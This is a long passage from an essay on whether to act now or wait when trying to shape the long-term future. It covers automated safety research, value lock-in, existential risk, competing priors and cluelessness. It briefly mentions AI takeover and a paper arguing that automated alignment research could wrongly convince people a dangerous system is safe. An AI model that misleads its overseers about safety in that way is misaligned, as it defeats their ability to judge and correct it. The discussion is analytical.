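But the agents relied heavily on knowledge that people had already produced. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods they proposed followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29 to 21 percent, though the size of the effect is uncertain because they tried this only once. The agents also needed tests that other researchers had designed. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no tests, because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models, which leaves the agents with no score to improve. If everyone had stopped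 doing safety research in 2015 to wait for better tools, the agents would have had much less research and far fewer tests to draw on.

Someone must also decide which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. They had a model write the proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and score them again. They then made 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that other experts would pick the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points.

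Fable 5 scored only 48 percent when it reasoned briefly, so more thinking seems to help it. But with 92 pairs, someone who guessed every time would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

These judgements are hard for people too. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to reach a considered opinion. The test also treats the researchers' preferences as the correct answers. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

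Models do much better when somebody has already chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate AI agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

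Other fields show a similar contrast. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had models read research up to 2025 and propose what to do next, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Whole fields can follow a bad fashion, though, so matching what researchers publish isn't the same as choosing well.

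In Ord's terms, machines are already good at specific research and much weaker at course setting. That strengthens his advice to do course setting first, at least until the machines improve. It also gives people a reason to develop ways of checking the machines' work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that automated researchers could help test methods for evaluating such work. But people would still need a way to judge those tests before relying on the results.

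The prospect of automation lowers the value of doing research now but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI will do a piece of research well before anyone needs it, and that in that case doing it now would be worth only 5 percent as much as it otherwise would. The expected value of doing it now is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, or 24 percent of what it would be if AI could never do it. A researcher who accepts these figures should look for a project that AI is less likely to finish in time, but if she can't find one, she may still have good reason to go ahead.

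Projects with many stages that must be done in order are good candidates for early research. Suppose that a project has five such stages, each with three months of thinking followed by nine months of waiting for results. People would take five years to finish it. Machines that could do all the thinking instantly would still take three years and nine months. If people need the answer in four years, somebody has to start within three months, even if such machines will soon exist.

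## Are the opportunities to act closing?

Every argument for waiting assumes that the chance to act will still exist when the waiting ends. There are four main ways to lose it:

- Humanity could die out.
- One set of values could gain permanent control, which is value lock-in.
- An institution could become hard to change after its founding, as the US Senate did.
- The people who are waiting could lose their money or abandon their purpose.

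Extinction and value lock-in would end everyone's chance to shape the long-term future. When an institution becomes hard to change, people lose one opportunity but may find others. A fund's failure leaves the opportunity open, and somebody else may take it.

A donor can partly protect her savings from theft and bad trustees by dividing them among several countries, but this won't help if humanity dies out. Savings can also be at risk because they have grown so large. In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Shulman pointed out that a foundation with half the world's wealth would probably face new taxes. Another commenter knew of no reliable way to pass resources on to future centuries, and considered this a major reason to spend them now.

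### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and quickly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some limit their use of it and survive, while others die. He called this stage the time of perils. On this view, humanity entered this stage when it built nuclear weapons, and will leave it within a few centuries by becoming wiser or by spreading to other planets. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six.

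The time of perils makes our own time special only if the danger is unusually high now and people today can reduce it. MacAskill notes that if the danger will be even higher in the future, people then may have more important work to do, and if it stays high for ever, humanity probably has no long future to protect.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much the expected value of the future depends on extinction risk falling. If each century of human life has value *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 percent, that equals the value of only four centuries.

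Suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*. She raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, so she adds *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. The risk *r* cancels out, so reducing it by a tenth adds a tenth of a century's value whether the world is very dangerous or fairly safe.

The result is very different if the danger soon passes. The table gives the value, in centuries, of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20 percent a century during the dangerous period and much lower afterwards.

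| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The case for urgent work holds only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad doubts both. People who think the danger is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful.

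Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting more as a single community. But if a country with a twentieth of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. Thorstad thinks this could not reduce the risk nearly enough. He also expects voters to reject any government that is far more patient than they are.

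Thorstad thinks the best argument for expecting the danger to pass is probably an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the worst threats come from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, though each country would rather leave the cost to others.

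Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, so removing it would barely change his total of one in six. MacAskill adds that a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone on two planets almost as easily as on one.

Thorstad's doubts weaken the case for long-term action now without strengthening the case for saving. If the risk stays at 20 percent a century, there is only about a 33 percent chance that anyone will be alive in five centuries to spend the money. A donor who accepts his argument has more reason to help people who are alive today or soon will be. He also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing the dangers for us. Much of the recent debate is about how such AI would affect our opportunities to act.

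### How values could become permanent

MacAskill's chapter associates the value lock-in view mainly with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In their account, an AI system learns to improve its own intelligence and, perhaps within weeks, becomes more capable than all of humanity. Its goals, or those of whoever controls it, then determine how the whole accessible universe is used. Anyone who could affect the outcome would have enormous leverage just before this happened, and later people would have almost none.

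Rulers have often tried to fix their subjects' values for ever, and most have failed, which seems to be evidence against anything so permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable while the wheel spins, but it still comes to rest. Rulers have failed because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and faced rebellions, foreign rivals and new inventions. He thinks AI could remove most of these obstacles.

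For example, a world government could train an AI system to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control of robot police and soldiers, and keep copies of it in many places. If later versions interpreted the constitution differently, officials could reload the original and ask it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court disagreed about what the US Constitution meant.

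Values could become permanent even without a world government. People who never died could keep their power indefinitely. Parents and companies might design new people or AI systems to share prevailing values, and zealots might alter their own minds so that their convictions could never change. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might hold them indefinitely.

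A ruler doesn't need to achieve all this at once. Forethought uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a ruler uses each period of control to secure a longer one. A government might be secure for only 10 years but use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. The last chance to stop it could therefore come long before its power is permanent, so people who wait for clear evidence of value lock-in might act too late.

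The same essay weakens the case for treating extinction as special. If humans die out but most other mammals survive, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species will eventually build a civilisation. If none does, he gives about a 50 percent chance that aliens will settle our part of the universe. On these figures, human extinction has only about a one in four chance of leaving the region empty. So even someone who works only to prevent extinction is relying on a judgement that the likely replacements wouldn't be much better than human civilisation.

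*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* grants that the events MacAskill describes could easily go either way and that their effects could last, but objects that he gives no evidence that we can predict whether those effects will make the future better or worse. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses lock-in to answer the objection from ignorance. If a donor can't tell which of two permanent outcomes is better, having to choose soon gives her no reason to prefer either.

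MacAskill's best reply is that some choices require less knowledge than others. A dictator who enjoys cruelty would probably use permanent power worse than an average person, and dictators are unusually likely to have such traits. A donor doesn't need a complete theory of value to try to keep such a person from taking over, but she would need to know much more to choose between two democratic constitutions.

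### Ord's prior

Extinction or value lock-in would prevent most later chances to change the future. Shulman used this effect, which we can call pre-emption, to argue that the probability of a decisive event should be concentrated in earlier times, though not the earliest, since hunter-gatherers had no means of fixing everyone's values. He thought the probability should rise as technology makes permanent control possible, and then fall because the outcome will probably have been settled already.

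Ord used pre-emption to challenge MacAskill's prior, the probability he assigns before considering any particular evidence. MacAskill argues that we should set this prior by treating ourselves as random members of everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion.

Ord instead imagined that each century has the same unknown chance of a decisive event, provided that none has happened yet. If every possible value of that chance is equally likely at first, and *n* centuries have passed without the event, the chance that it happens in the next century is

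1/(*n* + 2).

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so this gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000. But Ord thought we should count lives instead of years, because far more people are alive now than in most earlier centuries. Measured this way, the next century amounts to about a twentieth of human history so far, so the chance is about 1 in 20. He preferred a slightly different version that halves both figures. He offered the figures as illustrations, and his main point was that the prior should decline over time.

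MacAskill agreed that earlier generations should get more weight, but thought Ord had gone too far. He raised several objections:

- The same method would have told the first human that she had a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow.
- If exactly three people will ever live, their chances of being the most influential should add up to 1, but the method gives 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12, or 3/4.
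- The answer depends on where we start counting. If we count centuries from the Industrial Revolution, about two and a half centuries ago, the chance is 22 percent instead of 1 in 2,000.
- The method seems to give the same chance to a lock-in of fascist values, a lock-in of Kantian values, and a lock-in of any values at all, which is inconsistent.

Ord answered that the method suits events that prevent later ones, and that he wouldn't use it for qualities like strength when the total population is known. He would also start with a different probability for each kind of event and use the method only to update it as time passes. Counting lives makes the starting date less important, because so few people lived in early prehistory, although this helps much less if we start as recently as the Industrial Revolution.

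Ord admitted a further problem with the version that counts centuries, which gave humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without a decisive event. MacAskill suggested that so many uneventful centuries should make us expect a low chance of such an event in each century, and Ord accepted that this might weaken or remove his result.

Ord's criticism of MacAskill's prior is stronger than his defence of his own prior. If we assume a vast future and treat ourselves as random members of it, we conclude that extinction or permanent lock-in this century is almost impossible before considering any facts about weapons or AI. Those assumptions alone aren't enough to show that we are safe.

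The two men were also answering different questions. MacAskill was asking whether we are among the most influential people ever, and Ord was asking whether something decisive will happen soon. Ord's question matters more to a donor deciding whether to wait. But even his estimate of 1 in 20 leaves a 95 percent chance that her opportunity will survive the century, which is long enough to learn a great deal. To justify acting now on these grounds, she would usually need specific evidence that her opportunity is about to disappear.

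### People who thought time was short

Li Si, the adviser who told the king of Qin that he faced a unique moment, argued that the opportunity would close. He warned that if the king delayed, the rival lords would recover their strength and unite against him, and no later ruler, however virtuous, could conquer them. His fear had some basis, since other states had formed alliances against Qin before. But because the king attacked, we can't know whether he would have lost his chance by waiting.

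*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* lists many other periods that could have seemed decisive to the people living in them, including the beginnings of Christianity and Islam, the Reformation and both world wars. MacAskill uses these possible false alarms to estimate how much our own sense of importance should count. Suppose that people living at the most influential time would certainly have impressive evidence of it, but that people in one of every hundred other centuries would have equally impressive evidence. Such evidence would make it at most 100 times as likely that we live at the most influential time. A prior of 1 in 100,000 would rise only to about 1 in 1,000.

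If five centuries in a hundred would seem decisive, the evidence raises the odds by a factor of only 20, to about 1 in 5,000. By comparison, MacAskill says a well-run medical trial with a result just strong enough to publish may favour its hypothesis by a factor of about 3. In 2019, after weighing the features that make our time unusual, he put the chance that ours is the most influential time at between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he called the figures made-up and unstable.

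He also explains why we should suspect our reasoning. If the cards you deal come out in perfect order, you should doubt that anyone shuffled the pack, because an unshuffled pack explains the result much better than luck. Likewise, if your argument implies that you are among the most important people who will ever live, a mistake in the argument may be the better explanation.

But a donor can act now without believing so strong a claim. The commenter Greg Lewis pointed out that she only needs to compare the present with times her resources can reach, perhaps the next thousand years. MacAskill accepts the point, although he thinks even a small chance of reaching much later times could be valuable. He also thinks we are unlikely to be the most influential people of the next thousand years.

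The belief that time is short is a forecast, and it depends on the same limited knowledge as other forecasts. An early actor can't answer the objection just by claiming that time is short. But someone who saves money for a century is also relying on a forecast, because she assumes that nothing decisive will happen before her trustees spend it. If people are bad at predicting deadlines, both donors should be less confident.

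### MacAskill's later view

MacAskill now works on the transition to very advanced AI at Forethought. In his 2025 essay, he says it is reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have effects that last about as long as civilisation. He cites forecasts on the website Metaculus of a 77 percent chance of human-level AI by 2045 and a 90 percent chance by 2100. He also thinks it may already be possible for someone to start a process of lock-in that nobody later stops.

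This is a large change in emphasis from his earlier scepticism, but not a complete reversal. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, with more than half of that reduction coming from something other than extinction or AI takeover. Most of the variance would therefore remain for later people to influence. A donor who accepts his estimate has a strong reason to fund some work now, but still a reason to save.

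AI has kept improving quickly since he wrote the essay. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR can check.

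At that pace, task length grows about tenfold each year. If the trend continued for another year and held for the harder tasks too, models could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks, with a 50% success rate. This makes MacAskill's shorter timetable easier to believe. It is much weaker evidence about lock-in, which also depends on whether anyone uses AI to seize power and whether others can stop them.

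### Which problems can we leave to better AI?

If AI becomes far more capable than people, the comparative version of the objection takes a new form. We could leave our problems to a superintelligent adviser a few years from now instead of to our great-grandchildren. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a sceptic who says that our only job is to make sure such AI shares our aims. The sceptic argues that AI without those aims will take over, so our other plans won't matter, and that AI with them can solve the remaining problems better than we can.

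MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with the sceptic about some cases. If AI will soon transform the search for new medicines, spending more on searching by hand today has limited value. They would also leave most preparation for advanced nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to become experts in it.

Other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a president or company head might use moderately advanced AI to take control of a country. When superintelligent AI arrived, the people who had seized power would control it, so nobody else could use it to restore the old government.

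Some institutions are also taking shape now. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last important treaty had lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Rules for mining asteroids could become precedents for dividing up other star systems. They suggest applying such rules only after the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's, or making them temporary, which would suit people who know they may be wrong.

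MacAskill makes a similar argument about the character of AI models in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. A few people at a few companies decide how models behave when somebody asks for moral advice or tries to seize power, and he thinks these choices could influence the character of superintelligent AI. He would like models to help people reflect on their values, but thinks it would be a mistake for now to have them teach a particular moral theory as true.

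Ignorance can even help with one kind of early action. The United States and China don't know which of them will have the most powerful AI, so both could gain by agreeing in advance that the winner will share its resources. Suppose one of them has a 20 percent chance of winning everything, and the value it gets from resources rises with their square root. If all the resources are worth 1 to it, that gamble is worth 0.2, but a guaranteed fifth of the resources is worth about 0.45. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to agree, so waiting for better information would destroy the opportunity. Both countries would still need a way to make the other keep its promise.

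### Vigilance

People may often believe that the stakes are high and time is short without knowing what to do. Karnofsky (2021) wrote *Call to vigilance* for people in this position. He had just finished a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. Writers usually end such a series by asking readers to take a particular action, but Karnofsky thought there were too many open questions about which actions would help and which would do harm.

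He asked readers to do whatever seemed robustly good, and otherwise to prepare for later opportunities to act. A government lawyer might spend a few hours a week learning how AI models work, keep some savings, and avoid commitments that would stop her from changing jobs. She will understand advanced AI better than most of her colleagues if it arrives soon, and will have lost little if it takes much longer than she expects.

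People who stay vigilant can take the objection from ignorance seriously without leaving the problem to another generation. The person who learns more is also the one who will act, so she has less reason to worry that her successors will have different aims or lose her money. But she may never feel that she knows enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that rapid change has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Such a sign could stop people from treating each small advance as normal and putting off a decision again.

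Even a good warning helps only people who can respond in time. An engineer can change jobs in a few months, but governments may take years to negotiate a treaty, and an official may stay in office for four years after voters realise they chose badly. Someone who wants to influence treaties or elections has to begin well before she can be sure the danger is close.

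## If every generation knows less than the next, when should anyone act?

Karnofsky's lawyer may never feel she knows enough to act, and a whole civilisation could have the same problem. If we should leave long-term decisions to our successors because they will know more, they should leave those decisions to their own successors for the same reason. Each generation might be right to wait, but then nobody would ever act to benefit the long-term future.

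The philosopher John Pollock described a similar problem, in which an immortal woman owns a bottle of wine that keeps improving forever. She always does better by waiting another day, so she never drinks it. Moller (2006) applied similar reasoning to charity. Suppose that future deaths matter as much as present ones, that there will still be people to save, that saving them will get cheaper, and that donors can grow richer while they wait. Then it is hard to deny that donors should delay. Moller wanted to explain this view, not defend it. None of his assumptions depends on a particular date, so as long as they remain true, every generation has the same reason to delay.

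### When waiting stops paying

MacAskill considers this worry in a footnote and thinks the waiting would end. He expects us to learn less from each further delay, and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence. At some point we will lose more than we gain by waiting, and people should then spend a lot of what they have saved, especially at pivotal moments.

How soon people should act depends on how much they lose by waiting. Suppose people today have a 50 percent chance of using a resource well, a bad use only wastes it, and each century of learning removes a fifth of the remaining chance of error. Their chance of success rises to 60 percent after one century, 68 percent after two and about 95 percent after ten. The table shows when they should act if they also lose a fixed share of the opportunity each century.

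| Share of the opportunity lost each century | Best time to act |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | After 62 centuries |
| 2% | After 8 centuries |
| 10% | After 2 centuries |
| 20% | Now |

The top row covers only the loss MacAskill mentions, for a civilisation that could last a billion years. There, the regress ends only after about six thousand years. People have reason to act much sooner only if they might lose the opportunity in other ways, such as extinction or the theft of their savings. Interest on the savings would lengthen the delays.

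The right moment to act would be hard to recognise, because people are bad at judging how much remains to be discovered. In 1894, the American physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the grand underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established. Over the next eleven years, physicists discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Einstein published the special theory of relativity. Donors would stop waiting too soon if they trusted a judgement like Michelson's, but would wait forever if they always expected another discovery as important as Einstein's.

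She doesn't need to find the exact date. If she loses 2 percent of the opportunity each century, acting any time between the fifth and twelfth centuries achieves about 97 percent of the best possible result.

She can also check whether new evidence is still changing her decision. Suppose her trustees review their plans every ten years, and the last eight reviews changed nothing. The rule Ord used for decisive events, 1/(*n* + 2), gives a one in ten chance that the next review will change something. If that chance is worth less than what they would lose by waiting ten more years, they should act. This test could fail badly if a single discovery would overturn all their plans. Eight unchanged reviews might also mean that nobody is learning anything relevant, in which case the trustees are no better placed to decide than the donor was.

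### Ignorance that time may not cure

Cluelessness means having no adequate grounds for judging whether an act's total long-run effects are better or worse than those of an alternative. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) distinguishes a simple form, which she considers harmless, from a complex form, which she takes more seriously.

Suppose you stop to help an old woman across a road. The two of you slightly delay other people, who delay others, until somebody conceives a different child than they otherwise would have. What that child and its descendants do will probably matter far more than the woman's safe crossing. Greaves argues that we can't expect such effects to fade or cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, their total will on average be about 80 units from zero.

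This is a case of simple cluelessness. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. We should therefore treat the two as equally likely, so they cancel out in the expected value even though the actual effects don't. That leaves the benefit to the woman, which favors helping her.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, partly because parents may have fewer children when more of them survive, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign funding might also make governments less inclined to provide good health care themselves. These arguments aren't symmetrical,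 and we can't treat each side as 50 percent likely just because they are inconclusive. A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), rejects Greaves's distinction and argues that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that in such cases our evidence doesn't support any exact probability, so we should represent our beliefs by a set of probability functions that all fit the evidence. He defends the maximality rule as a plausible way to choose. Under this rule, we should prefer one act to another only if it has a higher expected value under every function in the set.

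Suppose that an act does 1 unit of foreseeable good, and in the long run does either 100 units of good, with probability *p*, or 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

1 + 100(2*p* − 1).

If our evidence allows any *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value could be anything from −19 to 21, so we have no reason to prefer either the act or doing nothing. Mogensen similarly argues that someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, or vice versa. The first could save a young child's life for about $4,500, while the second spent an average of about $7,500 to grant the wish of a critically ill child.

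*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that the rule's verdict can depend on an arbitrary boundary. In the example, the act is better than doing nothing only if the lowest allowed value of *p* is above 0.495. Raising that minimum from 0.494 to 0.496 would therefore take us from no preference to a firm one, though nobody could tell which figure the evidence supported.

A commenter on a forum post about *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* doubted that the argument reveals anything permanent about our situation, and thought it showed only that the world is complex and that we should think carefully. The commenter added that similar arguments apply to self-interest, yet nobody takes them as a reason to walk into the road without looking. Greaves makes a related point about choosing a career or having children, where people also have conflicting reasons and most manage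 to decide.

Even imprecise beliefs can improve with evidence. Suppose we start with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the probability that the long-run effect is good. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the effect is good as if it isn't moves the range to between 0.87 and 0.94. But if we start with every probability from 0 to 1, the same evidence leaves the range unchanged. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that beliefs this imprecise make it impossible to learn from experience in some cases, and counts this against holding them. Greg Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats complex cluelessness as fragile belief, which further evidence or thought could easily change. If he is right, research could help with many of the cases that worry Greaves.

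### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Research is less likely to help if the problem is that we can't imagine what might happen. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we are unaware of many of the futures that matter, so we can't simply list the outcomes and multiply their values by their probabilities. DiGiovanni argues that our intuitions about which strategy is better can't properly account for these futures either. A broader kind of expected value allows for them, but DiGiovanni concludes that we still can't use it to compare strategies.

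A donor in 1600 could not have assigned any probability to nuclear winter, because she had no idea it was possible. We may be just as ignorant of the technologies and ideas that will matter most in the year 3000.

Later generations can overcome some of this ignorance, as scientists did when they eventually thought of nuclear winter. But people in the year 3000 will also face a distant future with possibilities they haven't imagined. For effects that last millions of years, a few centuries of learning might remove only a small part of the ignorance. DiGiovanni's argument has much less force over short periods, because an idea nobody has thought of yet is unlikely to change our view that a nuclear war next year would be a disaster for people alive today.

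### How quickly do predictable effects fade?

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, sets these difficulties aside and assumes we can give every outcome an exact probability. He asks how long the effects of work on the far future must last for it to do more good than helping people now.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spent on public health, it would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spent on preventing extinction, it would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for those thousand years, they could raise this chance by one percentage point. The money buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so it raises the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion. He chose this very low figure to tilt the comparison against longtermism.

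The benefit then lasts until some event makes it irrelevant. For instance, a later disaster might destroy civilisation anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might eventually have taken its place. If such events happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that the original act still makes a difference after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). The table shows the expected good from the work on extinction if the public health work does 1 unit of good.

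| Average rate of such events | If humanity settles other stars | If humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

If humanity settles other stars, the two options are equally good when *r* is about 0.000135 a year. At that rate, the act has about a 26 percent chance of still mattering after 10,000 years. If humanity stays on Earth, work on extinction is better only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, so its effects must last more than 80 million years on average. But this second result depends heavily on Tarsney's cautious assumptions. If the money reduced the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system eventually supported a hundred times as much value as it does now, work on extinction would be better as long as *r* was below about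 0.006.

Uncertainty also helps the longtermist. Suppose she thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle other stars and, if it does, only a one in a thousand chance that *r* is as low as one in a million. The expected value of preventing extinction is still at least 47 times that of public health. But nearly all of this value depends on a one in a million combination of assumptions, and on the tiny chance that her money makes any difference. Tarsney is uneasy about basing decisions on probabilities this small. He also warns that the case for longtermism may be harder to make if we use imprecise probabilities or allow for possibilities we haven't conceived of.

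Tarsney thinks that if longtermism fails in this way, it will be because of our ignorance rather than a lack of power. Someone who knew the chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it. Our successors will never know that much, but they may learn which laws and institutions tend to last. If they do, the effects of their efforts will fade more slowly than those of ours.

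### Why permanent ignorance is no reason to wait

If nobody can ever judge the long-run effects of their actions, longtermists face the same problem at every date. A donor's trustees in two hundred years will be as clueless about their distant future as she is about hers, so she gains nothing by leaving the decision to them.

She also can't assume saving is the safe choice. A large fund affects which companies can raise money, which causes become powerful and, eventually, which people are born. Its long-run effects are as obscure as those of spending the money now. If these effects are too obscure for her to rank any two acts, the maximality rule gives her no more reason to save than to spend.

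Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, suggest two alternatives if we can't yet expect any direct longtermist project to do more good than the best short-term ones. We could fund research into the long-run effects of different projects, or save our money until a better opportunity appears. Both suggestions are sensible if someone can reduce our ignorance, but otherwise neither would help us find a better project.

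The comparative version of the objection therefore applies only when we are deeply ignorant now and people can remedy that before the chance to act is gone. Suppose, using MacAskill's figures, that a donor has a 60 percent chance of success and her successors could have an 80 percent chance, and that mistakes do as much harm as successes do good. If her successors are certain to reach 80 percent, she should wait if the opportunity has more than a one in three chance of lasting. If they have only an even chance of reaching 80 percent and otherwise stay at 60, the opportunity must have more than an even chance of lasting.

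The answer depends on the decision. Astronomers can usually find out within a few years whether a newly discovered asteroid threatens Earth, but we may never know which of two constitutions would make people happier in a million years. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) suggests that longtermism may hold for a smaller range of decisions than many of its supporters think. A donor could accept this and still support asteroid surveys.

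### Acting when the ignorance may last

One proposal is robust satisficing, which means choosing a plan that does well enough in a wide range of possible futures, even if another plan would do better in some of them. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed ways to test plans against large numbers of simulated futures. Mogensen and Thorstad examined robust satisficing as a rule for long-term policy. An early actor who followed it might build up food reserves that would help after a war, a volcanic eruption or a crop disease, instead of preparing only for the danger she thought most likely.

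The main objection, which Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, is that the rule may rely on hidden probabilities. Suppose a plan succeeds in nine futures out of ten. If we split the future where it fails into twenty slightly different versions, the plan succeeds in only nine out of 29. We seem to need some idea of how likely the futures are to say which list is fairer. Greaves describes the same difficulty with a book whose colour you don't know. The chance that it is red seems to be a half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but much lower if you list every colour. A list of futures also leaves out any that nobody has imagined.

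Early actors could also preserve options by trying to prevent extinction, avoiding laws that nobody can change, and building up money and skills useful for many purposes. The long reflection is an ambitious version of this idea. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley compare the world to a golf ball that the wind is blowing around a green. We can't predict the ball's path, but we know it will stay in a hole if it falls into one. Extinction is like a hole, so we can have a reason to avoid it even if we can't predict what humanity would do if it survived.

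We do have to judge that survival would be better than extinction, and Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that some moral views reject this. Options are also valuable only if later people will use them well. Quasi-option value disappears if nobody learns anything, and keeping every option open includes keeping the option to build terrible weapons. So preserving options makes most sense when we expect our successors to become wiser, and it is much harder to justify if our ignorance is permanent.

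The remaining approach is to concentrate on effects we can foresee. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Against Longtermism*, recommends looking ahead several decades to a hundred years. He would still have us work hard to prevent nuclear war, because it would be terrible for us, our children and our grandchildren. He thinks speculating about the next million years could confuse this simple reasoning. For example, a war that nearly destroyed civilisation might delay the invention of worse weapons and teach the survivors to be careful. If a longtermist thought there was a 51 percent chance that such a war would be better in the long run, she might have to support it. An early actor who took Schwitzgebel's advice would work on arms control and vaccines rather than trying to shape the year 10,000.

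But distant effects still matter when we can't foresee them. In cases of simple cluelessness, we can ignore them because they cancel out in expectation, but in the bed net case we can't assume they do. Schwitzgebel's answer is partly moral. He thinks we can reasonably care much more about our own children and society than about people a million years from now. A longtermist who cares equally about everyone can't accept that answer. If she can't rank two acts by their distant effects, the maximality rule still permits her to choose the one with the better foreseeable results, but it doesn't imply that this choice is better.
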